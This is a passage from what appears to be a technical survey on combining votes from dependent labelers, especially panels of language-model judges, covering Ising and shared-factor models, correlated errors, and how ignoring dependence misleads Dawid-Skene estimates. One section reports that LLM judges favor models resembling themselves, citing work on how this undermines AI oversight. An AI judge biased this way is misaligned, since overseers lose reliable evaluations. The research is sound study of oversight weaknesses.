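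$$P(v\mid y)=\frac{1}{Z_y}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i^{(y)}v_i+\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}^{(y)}v_iv_j\Big),$$

where $Z_y$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The *field* $h_i^{(y)}$ sets voter $i$'s own tendency to vote yes when the truth is $y$. The *coupling* $W_{ij}^{(y)}$ is the amount that a yes from voter $j$ adds to the log-odds of a yes from voter $i$, with all other votes held fixed. Positive couplings make two voters agree more often than their individual rates imply, and negative ones make them agree less often. If every coupling is zero, this is the Dawid–Skene model for two labels.

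Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of the truth:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1\mid v)}{P(y=0\mid v)}=b+\sum_i\big(h_i^{(1)}-h_i^{(0)}\big)v_i+\sum_{i<j}\big(W_{ij}^{(1)}-W_{ij}^{(0)}\big)v_iv_j.$$

The constant $b$ collects the terms that don't depend on the votes. In general the log-odds are *quadratic*, since they contain products of two votes. But if the couplings are the same for both labels, every term in the last sum is zero, and the best rule is a weighted vote again.

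The weights do change, however. Suppose two voters are each right 80% of the time on either label, and are wrong together on 10% of items instead of the 4% that independence implies. Their coupling is then about 1.95 under both labels. They are both right on 70% of items, so when they agree, the odds that they are right are 7 to 1, compared with 16 to 1 under independence. Each vote gets a weight of 0.97 instead of 1.39. For exact copies the weight falls to 0.69, half of what a single such voter would get, so the pair counts as one voter.

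When the couplings differ by label, no set of fixed weights gives the right odds. Suppose that the same two voters err independently when the true answer is yes, but that when it is no, they tend to fall for the same false alarms and are wrong together on 16% of items:

| Votes | Probability if the truth is yes | Probability if the truth is no | Odds in favor of yes | Odds assuming independence |
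|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 0.64 | 0.16 | 4 | 16 |
| One yes, one no | 0.32 | 0.08 | 4 | 1 |
| Both no | 0.04 | 0.76 | 1/19 | 1/16 |

A second yes adds no evidence to the first. False alarms mostly come in pairs here, so a lone yes is unlikely to be a false alarm. A weighted vote can't represent this, because each voter's yes adds a fixed amount regardless of how the other voter votes. The quadratic rule has a product term that cancels the second yes.

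Couplings also add many unknowns that must be estimated from the votes. With four voters, couplings that are the same for both labels raise the number of unknowns from 9 to 15, which equals the number of free proportions in the votes. Couplings that differ by label raise it to 21, more than the votes can determine.

### Shared factors

If ten judges all prefer long answers, describing that one preference would take 45 couplings, one for each pair of judges. It is simpler to model the preference as a *shared factor*, an unobserved property of items, other than the truth, that affects several voters' votes. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) name verbosity, style and training artifacts as likely factors in their paper on *CARE*, a method for combining the scores of language-model judges.

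In the usual form of the model, each item has a value $z$ of the factor, drawn from a standard normal distribution regardless of the true label, and

$$P(v_i=1\mid y,z)=\sigma(a_iy+b_i+\lambda_iz),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The *loading* $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly voter $i$ responds to the factor. Votes are independent given $y$ and $z$ together. They are not independent given $y$ alone, because one judge's vote gives a hint about $z$ and hence about the other judges' votes. To find the log-odds of the truth, one averages over the unknown factor separately for each label, where $\pi$ is the share of items labeled yes and $\phi$ is the normal density:

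$$\ln\frac{P(y=1\mid v)}{P(y=0\mid v)}=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\ln\frac{\int\prod_iP(v_i\mid 1,z)\,\phi(z)\,dz}{\int\prod_iP(v_i\mid 0,z)\,\phi(z)\,dz}.$$

A factor with two values, such as whether an answer is long or short, shows the effect without integrals. Suppose half of all answers are long, and each of three judges approves 90% of good long answers, 70% of good short ones, 50% of bad long ones and 10% of bad short ones. Over all lengths, each judge approves 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If the judges' votes were independent given whether the answer is good, three approvals would favor "good" by about 19 to 1. Averaging over length gives only 8.5 to 1, because all three judges approve one in eight bad long answers.

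When the loadings are small, the shared-factor model is approximately an Ising model. For a given label, let $p_i$ be the chance that voter $i$ votes yes when $z=0$. To first order, the factor multiplies the probability of the votes by $e^{uz}$, where $u=\sum_i\lambda_i(v_i-p_i)$. The average of $e^{uz}$ over a standard normal $z$ is $e^{u^2/2}$, and expanding the square produces a term $\lambda_i\lambda_jv_iv_j$ for every pair. So the coupling between two voters is approximately the product of their loadings, whichever label is correct. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves that the error in this approximation is at most third order in the loadings. The matrix of these products has rank one, or at most $r$ with $r$ factors, so the couplings are called *low-rank*. A strong factor also creates interactions among larger groups of voters, which pairwise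 couplings can't capture.

Since the approximate couplings are the same for both labels, a weighted vote is nearly the best rule when the factor is weak. The same expansion gives the weight of voter $i$ as

$$a_i-\lambda_i\sum_k\lambda_k\big(p_k^{(1)}-p_k^{(0)}\big),$$

where $p_k^{(1)}$ and $p_k^{(0)}$ are the values of $p_k$ for the two labels. If the judges are better than chance and all like long answers, those who like them most lose the most weight, and the discount grows as more such judges join the panel. A judge who dislikes long answers gains weight, because its bias offsets the others'.

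The correct answer produces the same kind of pattern in the votes as a shared factor does. Under conditional independence, the covariance between two votes is a product of one number per voter, and each number measures that voter's accuracy. A shared factor also produces such products, but the numbers then measure something like a preference for longer answers. After separating shared causes from direct links between judges, Zhao and colleagues therefore still have to decide which shared cause is quality. By default they choose the strongest, which works only if the judges agree about quality more than about anything else. Their alternatives include using a small set of human ratings.

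### Item difficulty

Voters can also make mistakes on the same items without any contact or common taste, because some items are harder. Suppose two voters are each right on 90% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, the two kinds are equally common, and the voters err independently within each kind. They are both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of easy items and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of hard ones, which averages to 8.5%. Each voter is right on 75% of all items, so if their errors were independent overall, they would both be wrong on only 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%. When one voter is wrong, the item is probably hard, so the other voter's chance of being wrong rises from 25% to 34%.

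Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced a model called GLAD that gives each voter an ability $\alpha_i$ and each item a difficulty $1/\beta_t$, with $\beta_t$ positive. The log-odds that voter $i$ labels item $t$ correctly are the product

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}=\alpha_i\beta_t.$$

A voter with ability zero guesses, and one with negative ability tends to reverse the labels. In the example above, both voters could have ability 1, with $\beta$ equal to 2.20 for easy items and 0.41 for hard ones. GLAD assumes that votes are independent given the truth and the difficulty, and it uses EM to jointly estimate the labels, abilities and difficulties.

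In one simulation in the GLAD paper, 50 voters labeled 1,000 images, half of them easy. Everyone was right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good voters were right 95% of the time and bad voters 54%. GLAD mislabeled 4.5% of the images, the Dawid–Skene model 8.4% and the majority vote 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad voters as 25 to 1, but this is almost certainly reversed. With 48 good voters out of 50, the majority would almost never be wrong, while with only two good voters, its error rate would be roughly the one reported.

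On that reading, the Dawid–Skene model struggles because the easy images raise the bad voters' overall accuracy to 77%, which gives each of them about a third of a good voter's weight. On the hard images, where the weights matter, a bad voter should get about an eighteenth. Whitehill and colleagues also tried GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles, which online workers had sorted into genuine and social ones, and it classified 78.1% correctly, compared with 71.9% for the majority vote. They didn't report the Dawid–Skene model's accuracy on the photographs, so the gain may come from weighting the voters rather than from modeling difficulty.

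Difficulty in GLAD makes votes less informative but not misleading, since a voter with positive ability is right at least half the time on every two-way item. Shared factors, however, can push most voters toward the wrong label. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, on 51 of 1,000 three-label items, all nine judges missed the label that most human annotators had chosen. If the judges had guessed independently and at random on every item, all nine would have missed on only about 26. So the kind of difficulty in GLAD can't account for those shared mistakes.

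### A few strong ties or many weak ones

Voters may also form *nested groups*, arranged like a tree. Each group has a shared answer that depends on the truth, and each member votes for that answer with occasional slips. Suppose the shared answers are right 90% of the time and members' votes match them 95% of the time. Two members of the same group are then both wrong on 9.3% of items, while two members of different groups are both wrong on 2.0%. Voters in the same group agree often, and voters in different groups agree at a lower, roughly uniform rate.

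Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2016) developed a method for voters with this kind of hierarchical dependence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* describes it as suitable for crowd workers clustered by organization but poorly suited to language models, whose dependencies don't form a tree. For instance, a judge may share a provider with a second judge and a prompt with a third from a different provider.

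More generally, dependence is *sparse* when a few pairs of voters are related and the rest are conditionally independent, and *dense* when nearly every voter is slightly related to every other. Dense dependence can do more damage even if each tie is weak. A formula from survey sampling gives the *effective number of votes*:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. For equally accurate voters, this is the number of independent voters whose share of wrong votes would vary as much from item to item. A hundred voters who form 50 pairs of exact copies are worth 50. A hundred voters with a correlation of only 0.1 between every two are worth about 9, and adding more such voters can never take the number past 10.

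Sparse dependence also leaves more triplets of conditionally independent voters, which methods like Fu and colleagues' need. There are many such triplets among the 50 pairs and none among the densely related voters.

### How closely language models' errors are related

In panels of language-model judges, most pairs of judges seem to make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them worth 2.18 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labeling products for online shops, measured correlations for all 210 pairs of 21 judge configurations. The average was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The between-family average would be near zero if only models from the same family were dependent. *How Many Humans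 Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) used 32 judges and still found them worth only 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes on three tasks.

These correlations don't measure conditional dependence exactly, because they pool items with different true labels. The three over-cautious radiologists from the previous section, who catch every cancer but flag half of the healthy scans, have an error correlation of 0.33 even though they are conditionally independent. All their mistakes fall on healthy scans, so when one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. Some of the correlation between judges could likewise come from labels on which every judge makes more mistakes.

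Couplings avoid this problem because they describe votes given the label. The conference poster for *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* reports average couplings within and between model families, estimated without an answer key:

| Task | Anthropic models | Meta models | DeepSeek models | Between families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of search results | 0.400 | 0.397 | 0.475 | 0.375 |
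| Toxicity of comments | 0.441 | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.296 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.316 | 0.152 | 0.098 | 0.111 |

The poster describes couplings as consistently larger within families than between them, but the DeepSeek models are an exception on summaries. On relevance, models from different families are almost as strongly coupled as models from the same family. These estimates depend on how well the Ising model inferred the labels.

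When questions have more than two possible answers, another measure of dependence is how often models that are wrong choose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues measured this for the 71 models on Helm and for 349 models that had each answered 12,032 questions for a HuggingFace leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Even people who had never met would agree more often than random picks, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But agreement of this kind still violates conditional independence, whatever makes the options tempting.

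Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agree most on their mistakes. Coming from the same company raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on HuggingFace, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6 points on HuggingFace. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed on more of their shared mistakes than two average models did, by 13.5 points on Helm and 5 on HuggingFace. Errors in the answer key might explain part of this, since accurate models would tend to agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

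Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A CAPA value of 0 means that two voters agree no more often than their accuracies alone would lead us to expect, and the maximum is 1. The two voters in the difficulty example agree on 67% of items and would agree on 62.5% if they were independent, which gives a value of 0.12. For language models, CAPA uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, so a narrow preference counts for less than a confident one.

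Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band on two sets of difficult questions. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a significant cause of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Both studies used models that are now old, but there is no sign in the panels measured in 2026 that newer models err more independently.

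Shared mistakes can also connect a judge to the model whose answers it is judging. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. After controlling for accuracy, they found that every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B right on 67%, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%. If several judges on a panel resemble the model that wrote an answer, they are all more likely to mark it correct, which makes their votes depend on each other.

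## What goes wrong when dependence is left out

A model that wrongly assumes conditional independence can fail in two ways. It can misestimate the voters' accuracies, because shared mistakes raise agreement just as skill does. It can also count the same evidence more than once when it combines the votes, even if it has the correct accuracies. These errors are easy to confuse, but one can be severe when the other is harmless.

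### Agreement mistaken for accuracy

Suppose voter 1 is right on 90% of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. Voters 2 and 3 are each right on 60% and agree with each other on 95%. Voter 1's errors are independent of theirs, and all of this holds equally whether the correct answer is yes or no.

On the scale where chance is 0 and perfection is 1, the accuracies are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The average products of votes that involve voter 1 are therefore $E_{12}=E_{13}=0.8\times0.2=0.16$. If voters 2 and 3 were independent, $E_{23}$ would be 0.04, but agreement on 95% of the questions makes it $2\times0.95-1=0.90$. The three-voter formula then gives

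$$\hat a_1=\sqrt{\frac{0.16\times0.16}{0.90}}\approx0.169,\qquad \hat a_2=\hat a_3=\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times0.16}{0.16}}\approx0.949.$$

These values correspond to accuracies of 58% for voter 1 and 97% for the near-copies. Switching to EM doesn't help, because the wrong values reproduce the observed vote frequencies exactly and no other values can make the votes more probable.

Under conditional independence, two voters who agree on 95% of balanced questions must each be right at least 95% of the time, apart from the label swap, because nothing else in the model could produce so much agreement. Voter 1 agrees with the pair on only 58% of the questions, so it looks little better than a guesser.

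A weighted vote with these accuracies follows the near-copies whenever they agree and follows voter 1 on the 5% of questions where they split. The near-copies are both right on 57.5% of the questions, and voter 1 is right on 90% of the splits, which adds 4.5%. The fitted vote is therefore right 62% of the time, while voter 1 alone is right 90% of the time. The fitted probabilities give no hint of trouble:

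| Votes | Share of questions | True chance that the majority is right | Chance under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 55.5% | 93.2% | 99.95% |
| Voter 1 dissents | 39.5% | 14.6% | 99.90% |
| Voter 2 or voter 3 dissents | 5.0% | 90.0% | 58.4% |

On nearly 40% of the questions, the model gives 99.9% confidence to an answer that is right less than 15% of the time. Its probabilities, averaged over all the questions, imply an accuracy of about 98%.

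Much weaker dependence is enough to cause this kind of failure. Let $e^2$ stand for $E_{23}$, so that the fitted model gives each member of the pair a rescaled accuracy of $e$ and gives voter 1 a rescaled accuracy of $0.16/e$. Two independent voters of rescaled accuracy $e$ who agree carry as much weight as one voter of rescaled accuracy $2e/(1+e^2)$. The pair therefore outweighs voter 1 when

$$\frac{2e}{1+e^2}>\frac{0.16}{e},\qquad\text{that is, when } E_{23}>0.087.$$

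This happens once voters 2 and 3 agree on more than about 54.3% of the questions, whereas independent voters of their accuracy would agree on 52%. At that point, their error correlation is only 0.05, but the fitted vote's accuracy drops from 90% to 78%. The average error correlations in the panels of language-model judges were several times larger, although nearly all pairs in those panels were correlated, not just one.

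Equally good voters can also come out looking very different, as Walter and Irwig suspected of their X-ray readers. Suppose 5% of the men have the condition, and each of three readers catches 80% of the cases and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy men. The errors are independent except that readers 1 and 3 tend to flag the same healthy men. They both flag 3% of them, where independence implies 0.25%. With unlimited data, the Dawid–Skene model gives these estimates:

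| | True value | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Men with the condition | 5% | 9.4% |
| Cases caught by reader 1 or 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy men flagged by reader 1 or 3 | 5% | 1.3% |
| Cases caught by reader 2 | 80% | 45% |
| Healthy men flagged by reader 2 | 5% | 5% |

The model counts the shared false alarms as real cases, so reader 2 appears to have missed them. Under the fitted model, a man flagged by readers 1 and 3 but not by reader 2 has a 99.5% chance of being ill, while his true chance is 19%.

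Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, a thesis that Walter supervised, also reports that dependence between two observers makes both look more accurate than they are and the third look less accurate. The bias from shared false alarms is worse when the condition is rare. In the example above, if 30% of the men had the condition, reader 2's estimated share of cases caught would fall only to 73%, because shared false alarms would make up a smaller part of the apparent cases.

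Biostatisticians have known about this bias since at least 1985, when Vacek wrote about it. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives explicit formulas for the three-test case, which show how the associations between tests determine the estimated error rates and prevalence. It concludes that the formulas are reasonable under conditional independence but "clearly have no basis when it fails".

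### Why the votes can't reveal the mistake

In the example with the near-copies, even unlimited data can't expose the error. Comparing two accounts of the voters shows why. In the true account, their accuracies are 90%, 60% and 60%, and voters 2 and 3 share most of their mistakes. In the fitted account, their accuracies are 58%, 97% and 97%, and all three are conditionally independent.

Both accounts treat the two answers symmetrically. With votes coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the probability of any row of votes is then

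$$P(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\tfrac18\big(1+E_{12}x_1x_2+E_{13}x_1x_3+E_{23}x_2x_3\big).$$

The two accounts have the same values of $E_{12}$, $E_{13}$ and $E_{23}$, so they give the same probability to each of the eight possible rows, and therefore the same likelihood to every table of votes, however long. With a million more questions, we could estimate the three averages more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which account is correct.

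A test of fit compares the observed frequencies with those the model predicts. Here the two match, apart from sampling noise, so the test has no misfit to detect. Choosing between the accounts requires information besides the votes, such as the correct answers to some of the questions or knowledge of how voters 2 and 3 were produced.

The votes rule out most combinations of accuracies and dependence, including the possibility that all three voters are independent and 80% accurate. But the remaining combinations can still imply different correct answers, as these two do for 39.5% of the questions.

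Fitting the Dawid–Skene model to three voters uses all seven proportions in the data, leaving none to test the fit. Suppose a fourth voter is added who is right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of everyone else. Conditional independence implies that $E_{12}E_{34}$ and $E_{14}E_{23}$ are equal, since both would be the product of all four rescaled accuracies. But the first is 0.16 × 0.12 ≈ 0.019 and the second is 0.48 × 0.90 ≈ 0.43, so a test of fit would reject the model with a reasonable amount of data.

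However, the analyst can't tell from the rejection which voters are dependent. Voters 2 and 3 may be weak and nearly copies of each other, while voters 1 and 4 are good and independent. Or voters 2 and 3 may be independent and 97% accurate, while voters 1 and 4 are 58% and 56% accurate and share many of their mistakes. Each of the sixteen possible rows of votes has the same probability under both accounts.

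The near-copies can be modeled as matching, 97% of the time, some hidden property of the questions that agrees with the correct answer only about 61% of the time. The votes of voters 1 and 4 depend on the correct answer itself. An analyst can infer from the votes that there are two hidden properties, how closely they are related and which voters follow each one, but not which property is the correct answer. An analyst who picks the wrong one gets the second account.

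Adding more good, independent voters doesn't rule out the second account, but that account then requires a larger group of voters to share mistakes. This is usually less plausible, but an analyst who rejects the account for that reason is relying on an assumption about the voters, not on something learned from the votes. The assumption is risky for language models, because the larger group could easily be the one with shared training data.

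Researchers face the same problem when they evaluate medical tests without a gold standard (a definitive reference test). In *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, Albert and Dodd (2004) examined models that make different assumptions about how test results depend on each other given the true disease status. The estimated error rates were sensitive to these assumptions, yet it is "nearly impossible to distinguish between competing models", according to an NIH summary of the work. In a follow-up paper, Albert and Dodd found that this sensitivity disappeared when even a small percentage of the cases had gold-standard results.

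Subtil, de Oliveira and Gonçalves (2012), in *Conditional dependence diagnostic in the latent class model*, used simulations to examine the usual checks for dependence between medical tests, including plots of residual correlations and tests of fit, and warned that these can fail to identify it correctly. *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001) notes that classical methods need at least four tests before a model with dependence has a unique solution. With fewer tests, a Bayesian analysis can still produce estimates, but they rely on prior assumptions for information the data lack. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, analysts should ideally specify the dependence in advance, using knowledge of how the tests work.

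Some results are more reassuring. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated pairs of tests that were both affected by another characteristic of the patient. Ignoring the resulting dependence generally caused little bias, even when the characteristic had a moderate effect on the tests. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates and produced confidence intervals that contained the true value too rarely, but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as a gold standard.

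The voters' accuracy probably explains much of the difference between these results and the near-copies example. If two voters are each right 90% of the time, an error correlation of 0.05 raises their average product from 0.64 to 0.658, which hardly changes the estimates. If they are each right 60% of the time, the same correlation raises it from 0.04 to 0.088, and most of the agreement beyond chance then comes from shared mistakes. Ignoring dependence therefore distorts the estimates most when the voters are weak, and a test in clinical use is usually more than 60% accurate. In the near-copies example, assuming independence puts voter 1's accuracy at 58%, the same as using voter 3's votes as the answer key, so it has no advantage over a false gold standard.

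### Counting the same evidence twice

Now suppose the analyst is given the correct accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, and combines the votes as if they were independent. Voter 1 then outweighs the other two together, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. Assuming independence at this step loses no accuracy here, so all 28 points of lost accuracy came from misestimating the voters' accuracies. The probabilities are also nearly right. When all three voters agree, the formula gives 95% confidence, and the true figure is 93%. When voter 1 disagrees with the other two, the formula gives voter 1 an 80% chance of being right, and the true figure is 85%.

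Double counting can do harm by itself if there are enough copies, as when six copies of a weak voter outweighed a much stronger one. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives a less obvious example with only three judges. The two labels are equally common, and the analyst knows exactly how often each judge votes yes:

| Correct label | Judge 1 votes yes | Judge 2 votes yes | Judge 3 votes yes |
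|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 28.0% | 38.3% | 25.5% |
| No | 91.5% | 2.8% | 98.0% |

Judges 1 and 3 usually vote for the wrong answer, so a yes from either of them is evidence for no. Suppose judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes. If we assume their errors are independent, we multiply the odds of yes by 0.720/0.085 ≈ 8.5 for judge 1's vote, about 13.8 for judge 2's, and 0.255/0.980 ≈ 0.26 for judge 3's. The product is about 30, which gives yes a probability of 0.968, when its true probability is 0.038.

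The reversal occurs because judges 2 and 3 hardly ever both vote yes, least of all when yes is correct. On items whose correct label is yes, independence implies that both would vote yes 9.8% of the time, but they do so only 0.03% of the time. On items whose correct label is no, they do so 0.95% of the time. Two yes votes from these judges are therefore strong evidence for no. The couplings in this example are the same for both labels, so the best rule is still a weighted vote, but its weights differ from those computed from the voting rates alone. With the other two votes held fixed, changing judge 2's vote from no to yes divides the true odds of yes by about 8, whereas the independence-based rule counts this change as evidence for yes.

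The example proves that using the correct voting rates for each judge doesn't guarantee the correct label, but it doesn't show that such reversals are common. This row of votes occurs on only 0.25% of items. Over all items, the independence-based rule is wrong 16.2% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the best possible rule. Most of that difference comes from a more common pattern in which only judge 3 votes yes. The independence-based rule narrowly favors yes in that case, although no is three times as likely. The couplings in the example are also extreme, ranging from −4.8 to 4.5, whereas the average couplings estimated for real judges were between about 0.1 and 0.6.

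### Adding judges without limit

Condorcet's guarantee for large panels requires independent errors. The same paper proves that when errors are correlated, the rule that assumes independence can get a fixed share of items wrong however many judges are added, even when a better rule would make almost no mistakes.

Its first two theorems use the *Curie–Weiss model*, a version of the Ising model in which every pair of voters has the same coupling. With $K$ judges and votes coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the probability of a row of votes is

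$$P(x\mid y)\propto\exp\Big(\frac{\beta_y}{2K}\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2+h_y\sum_i x_i\Big).$$

The number $\beta_y$ sets how strongly the judges tend to vote alike when the correct label is $y$, and $h_y$ sets how much they lean toward yes. If $\beta_y$ is below 1, the average vote of a large panel settles at a single value. If $\beta_y$ is above 1 and the lean is very small, the average ends up near either $+m$ or $-m$, where $m$ is the positive solution of $m=\tanh(\beta_y m)$.

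The first theorem sets both leans to zero, with $\beta_0<1<\beta_1$. Each judge then votes yes half the time whatever the correct label is, so a single vote gives no information about the label. The independence-based rule therefore always picks the more common label, whatever the votes are. If a share $\pi$ of the items has the label yes, the rule's error is $\min(\pi,1-\pi)$. But the votes split about evenly when the correct label is no and lopsidedly, in either direction, when it is yes. If a rule instead answers yes whenever the square of the average vote exceeds a suitable cutoff, its error shrinks to zero as the panel grows.

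Few people would put judges on a panel who are individually no better than a coin, so the second theorem uses judges who beat chance on both labels. It makes $h_0$ a fixed negative number and sets $h_1=c/K$ for some positive $c$, which is just enough to make a panel facing a yes item tip toward yes more often than toward no. The probability that it tips toward yes approaches

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2cm}}.$$

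For example, let $\beta_0=0.5$, $h_0=-0.3$, $\beta_1=1.5$ and $c=0.5$, with the two labels equally common. Then $m\approx0.859$ and $p\approx0.702$, and a very large panel votes as follows:

| Correct label | How often | Share of judges voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| No | Always | 25.0% |
| Yes, and the panel tips toward yes | 70.2% of yes items | 92.9% |
| Yes, but the panel tips toward no | 29.8% of yes items | 7.1% |

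Each judge is right on 75% of the no items and about 67% of the yes items. The independence-based rule uses these two rates and answers yes when more than about 46% of the judges do. It therefore mislabels every yes item on which the panel tips toward no. As judges are added, its error approaches $\pi(1-p)\approx0.5\times0.298$, or about 15%, and it assigns higher odds to its wrong answers. If 7 of 100 judges voted yes, it would give odds of more than $10^{30}$ to 1 for no. The best rule's error approaches zero, because a no item normally gets 25% yes votes, so a share as low as 7% indicates a yes item.

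This advantage depends on having a large panel. With six judges and the same settings, enumerating all possible votes gives an error of 27.5% for the independence-based rule and 22.6% for the best rule. The two rules differ only on ties, which the independence-based rule counts as yes and the best rule counts as no. Six votes for no still favor no over yes.

The advantage also depends on being able to tell a panel that has tipped the wrong way from one voting normally. If ordinary no items also got 7% yes votes, no rule could separate them from the mislabeled yes items, and even the best possible rule would make errors. Both rules in the theorem also use quantities that an analyst without labels doesn't have. The paper acknowledges that its theorems concern the ideal rule under the true model, not a rule fitted to votes by EM.

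### When the decisions survive

Assuming conditional independence often works well in machine learning, even though the assumption is rarely true. *Naive Bayes* assumes that the features of an item are independent given its class, and it multiplies their probabilities just as the weighted vote does. *Beyond Independence* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1996) explains why it can work well anyway. To choose the right label, the classifier only needs its estimated probability to fall on the correct side of one half. If the true probability of yes is 0.6, a poor estimate of 0.999 still leads to the best available decision.

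Domingos and Pazzani (1997) show in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* that naive Bayes can make optimal decisions even when the features are far from independent given the class, although its probabilities are right only if they are independent. For example, naive Bayes is optimal for learning any conjunction, which is a concept that applies only to items that have every feature in a certain set.

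Treating dependent votes as independent can leave the decision unchanged. The clearest case is when every voter is duplicated the same number of times. If each appears three times, the log-odds computed under independence are three times too large but have the right sign, as long as the labels are equally common. Ignoring dependence is also harmless to decisions when the voters are equally accurate, are all related in the same way, and make errors equally often on both labels, because the best rule is then the majority vote under fairly general conditions. A sufficiently accurate voter can also outweigh weaker ones even when they are counted twice, as in the example with the near-copies.

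A third theorem in the paper on Ising models covers judges who share a factor, and its symmetric case shows how far confidence and decisions can come apart. Suppose each judge is right with probability $\sigma(a+\lambda z)$, where $z$ is a standard normal factor that all the judges share on an item. With equally common labels and a very large panel in which a share $s$ votes yes, the true log-odds of yes approach

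$$\frac{2a}{\lambda^2}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

This number stays finite as the panel grows, while the independence-based log-odds grow in proportion to the panel's size. Both are positive exactly when more than half of the judges vote yes, so they lead to the same decision. But if $a=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, the true probability of yes is the share of judges who voted for it. With 90 of 100 judges voting yes, that is about 90%, while the independence-based odds are more than 100 trillion to 1.

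The theorem also covers judges who lean toward one label. In that case, the independence-based rule and the best rule can make different decisions no matter how many judges vote, though the difference may be small. If every judge's log-odds of voting yes go up by 1 in this example, the best cutoff moves to 73% of the votes, while the independence-based rule uses about 70%. With unlimited judges, the best rule has an error rate of about 30.9%, and the independence-based rule has one of about 31.1%.

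Decisions are much less safe when some voters have more copies than others, because the formula then exaggerates the evidence on one side. Rare labels can also lead to wrong decisions, because duplication multiplies the evidence from the votes but not the prior odds. If a condition affects 10% of patients and three copies of a test with 80% accuracy all come back positive, the true chance of illness is 31%. Counting the three results as independent gives 88%. Anyone who uses the probabilities themselves, for instance to decide which items a specialist should check, will be misled even when every label is as good as it could be. In the panel of 100 judges, checking only items below 99% confidence would miss about three quarters of the mistakes.

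The defense of naive Bayes also assumes that its error rates come from labeled examples, so each feature's estimated reliability is about right. A Dawid–Skene model has to infer reliability from agreement between voters. This may not matter if every pair of voters is equally dependent. Three voters that are each 80% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.4 between every pair, would each appear to be 89% accurate, and the weighted vote would still be the majority vote. If the dependence is concentrated in a few voters, those voters gain weight and the independent ones lose it. At their true accuracy of 60%, the two near-copies had so little weight that counting them twice did no damage, but inferring their accuracy from agreement raised the estimate to 97%.

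## Learning which voters depend on each other

The Dawid–Skene model put the two near-copies at 97% accuracy because it could not represent shared mistakes. An analyst who knows that the two are linked can avoid this error by adding a fourth voter, who is right 80% of the time and errs independently. Voters 1, 2 and 4 are conditionally independent, and their votes have average products of 0.16 for voters 1 and 2, 0.48 for voters 1 and 4, and 0.12 for voters 2 and 4. The three-voter formula gives voter 1 a rescaled accuracy of $\sqrt{0.16\times0.48/0.12}=0.8$ and voter 2 one of 0.2, which correspond to their correct accuracies of 90% and 60%.

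The hard part is finding out which voters to treat as dependent. Between 2016 and 2024, weak supervision researchers tried asking the user, inferring dependencies from the votes, and identifying them from the voters' code or wording. Most of their voters were keyword rules and dictionary lookups.

### Links declared by the user

In *Data Programming*, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) proposed that users write labeling functions instead of labeling items by hand. Each function returns $+1$ or $-1$, or 0 if it abstains. In the basic model, function $i$ votes on an item with probability $\beta_i$ and, when it votes, is right with probability $\alpha_i$. The functions' outputs are independent given the correct label. This is the one-coin model with abstention added. The fitted label probabilities then serve as training labels for a classifier that uses the items' own features, so it can also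 label items on which every function abstained.

To allow for dependence, they rewrite the model as a *factor graph*:

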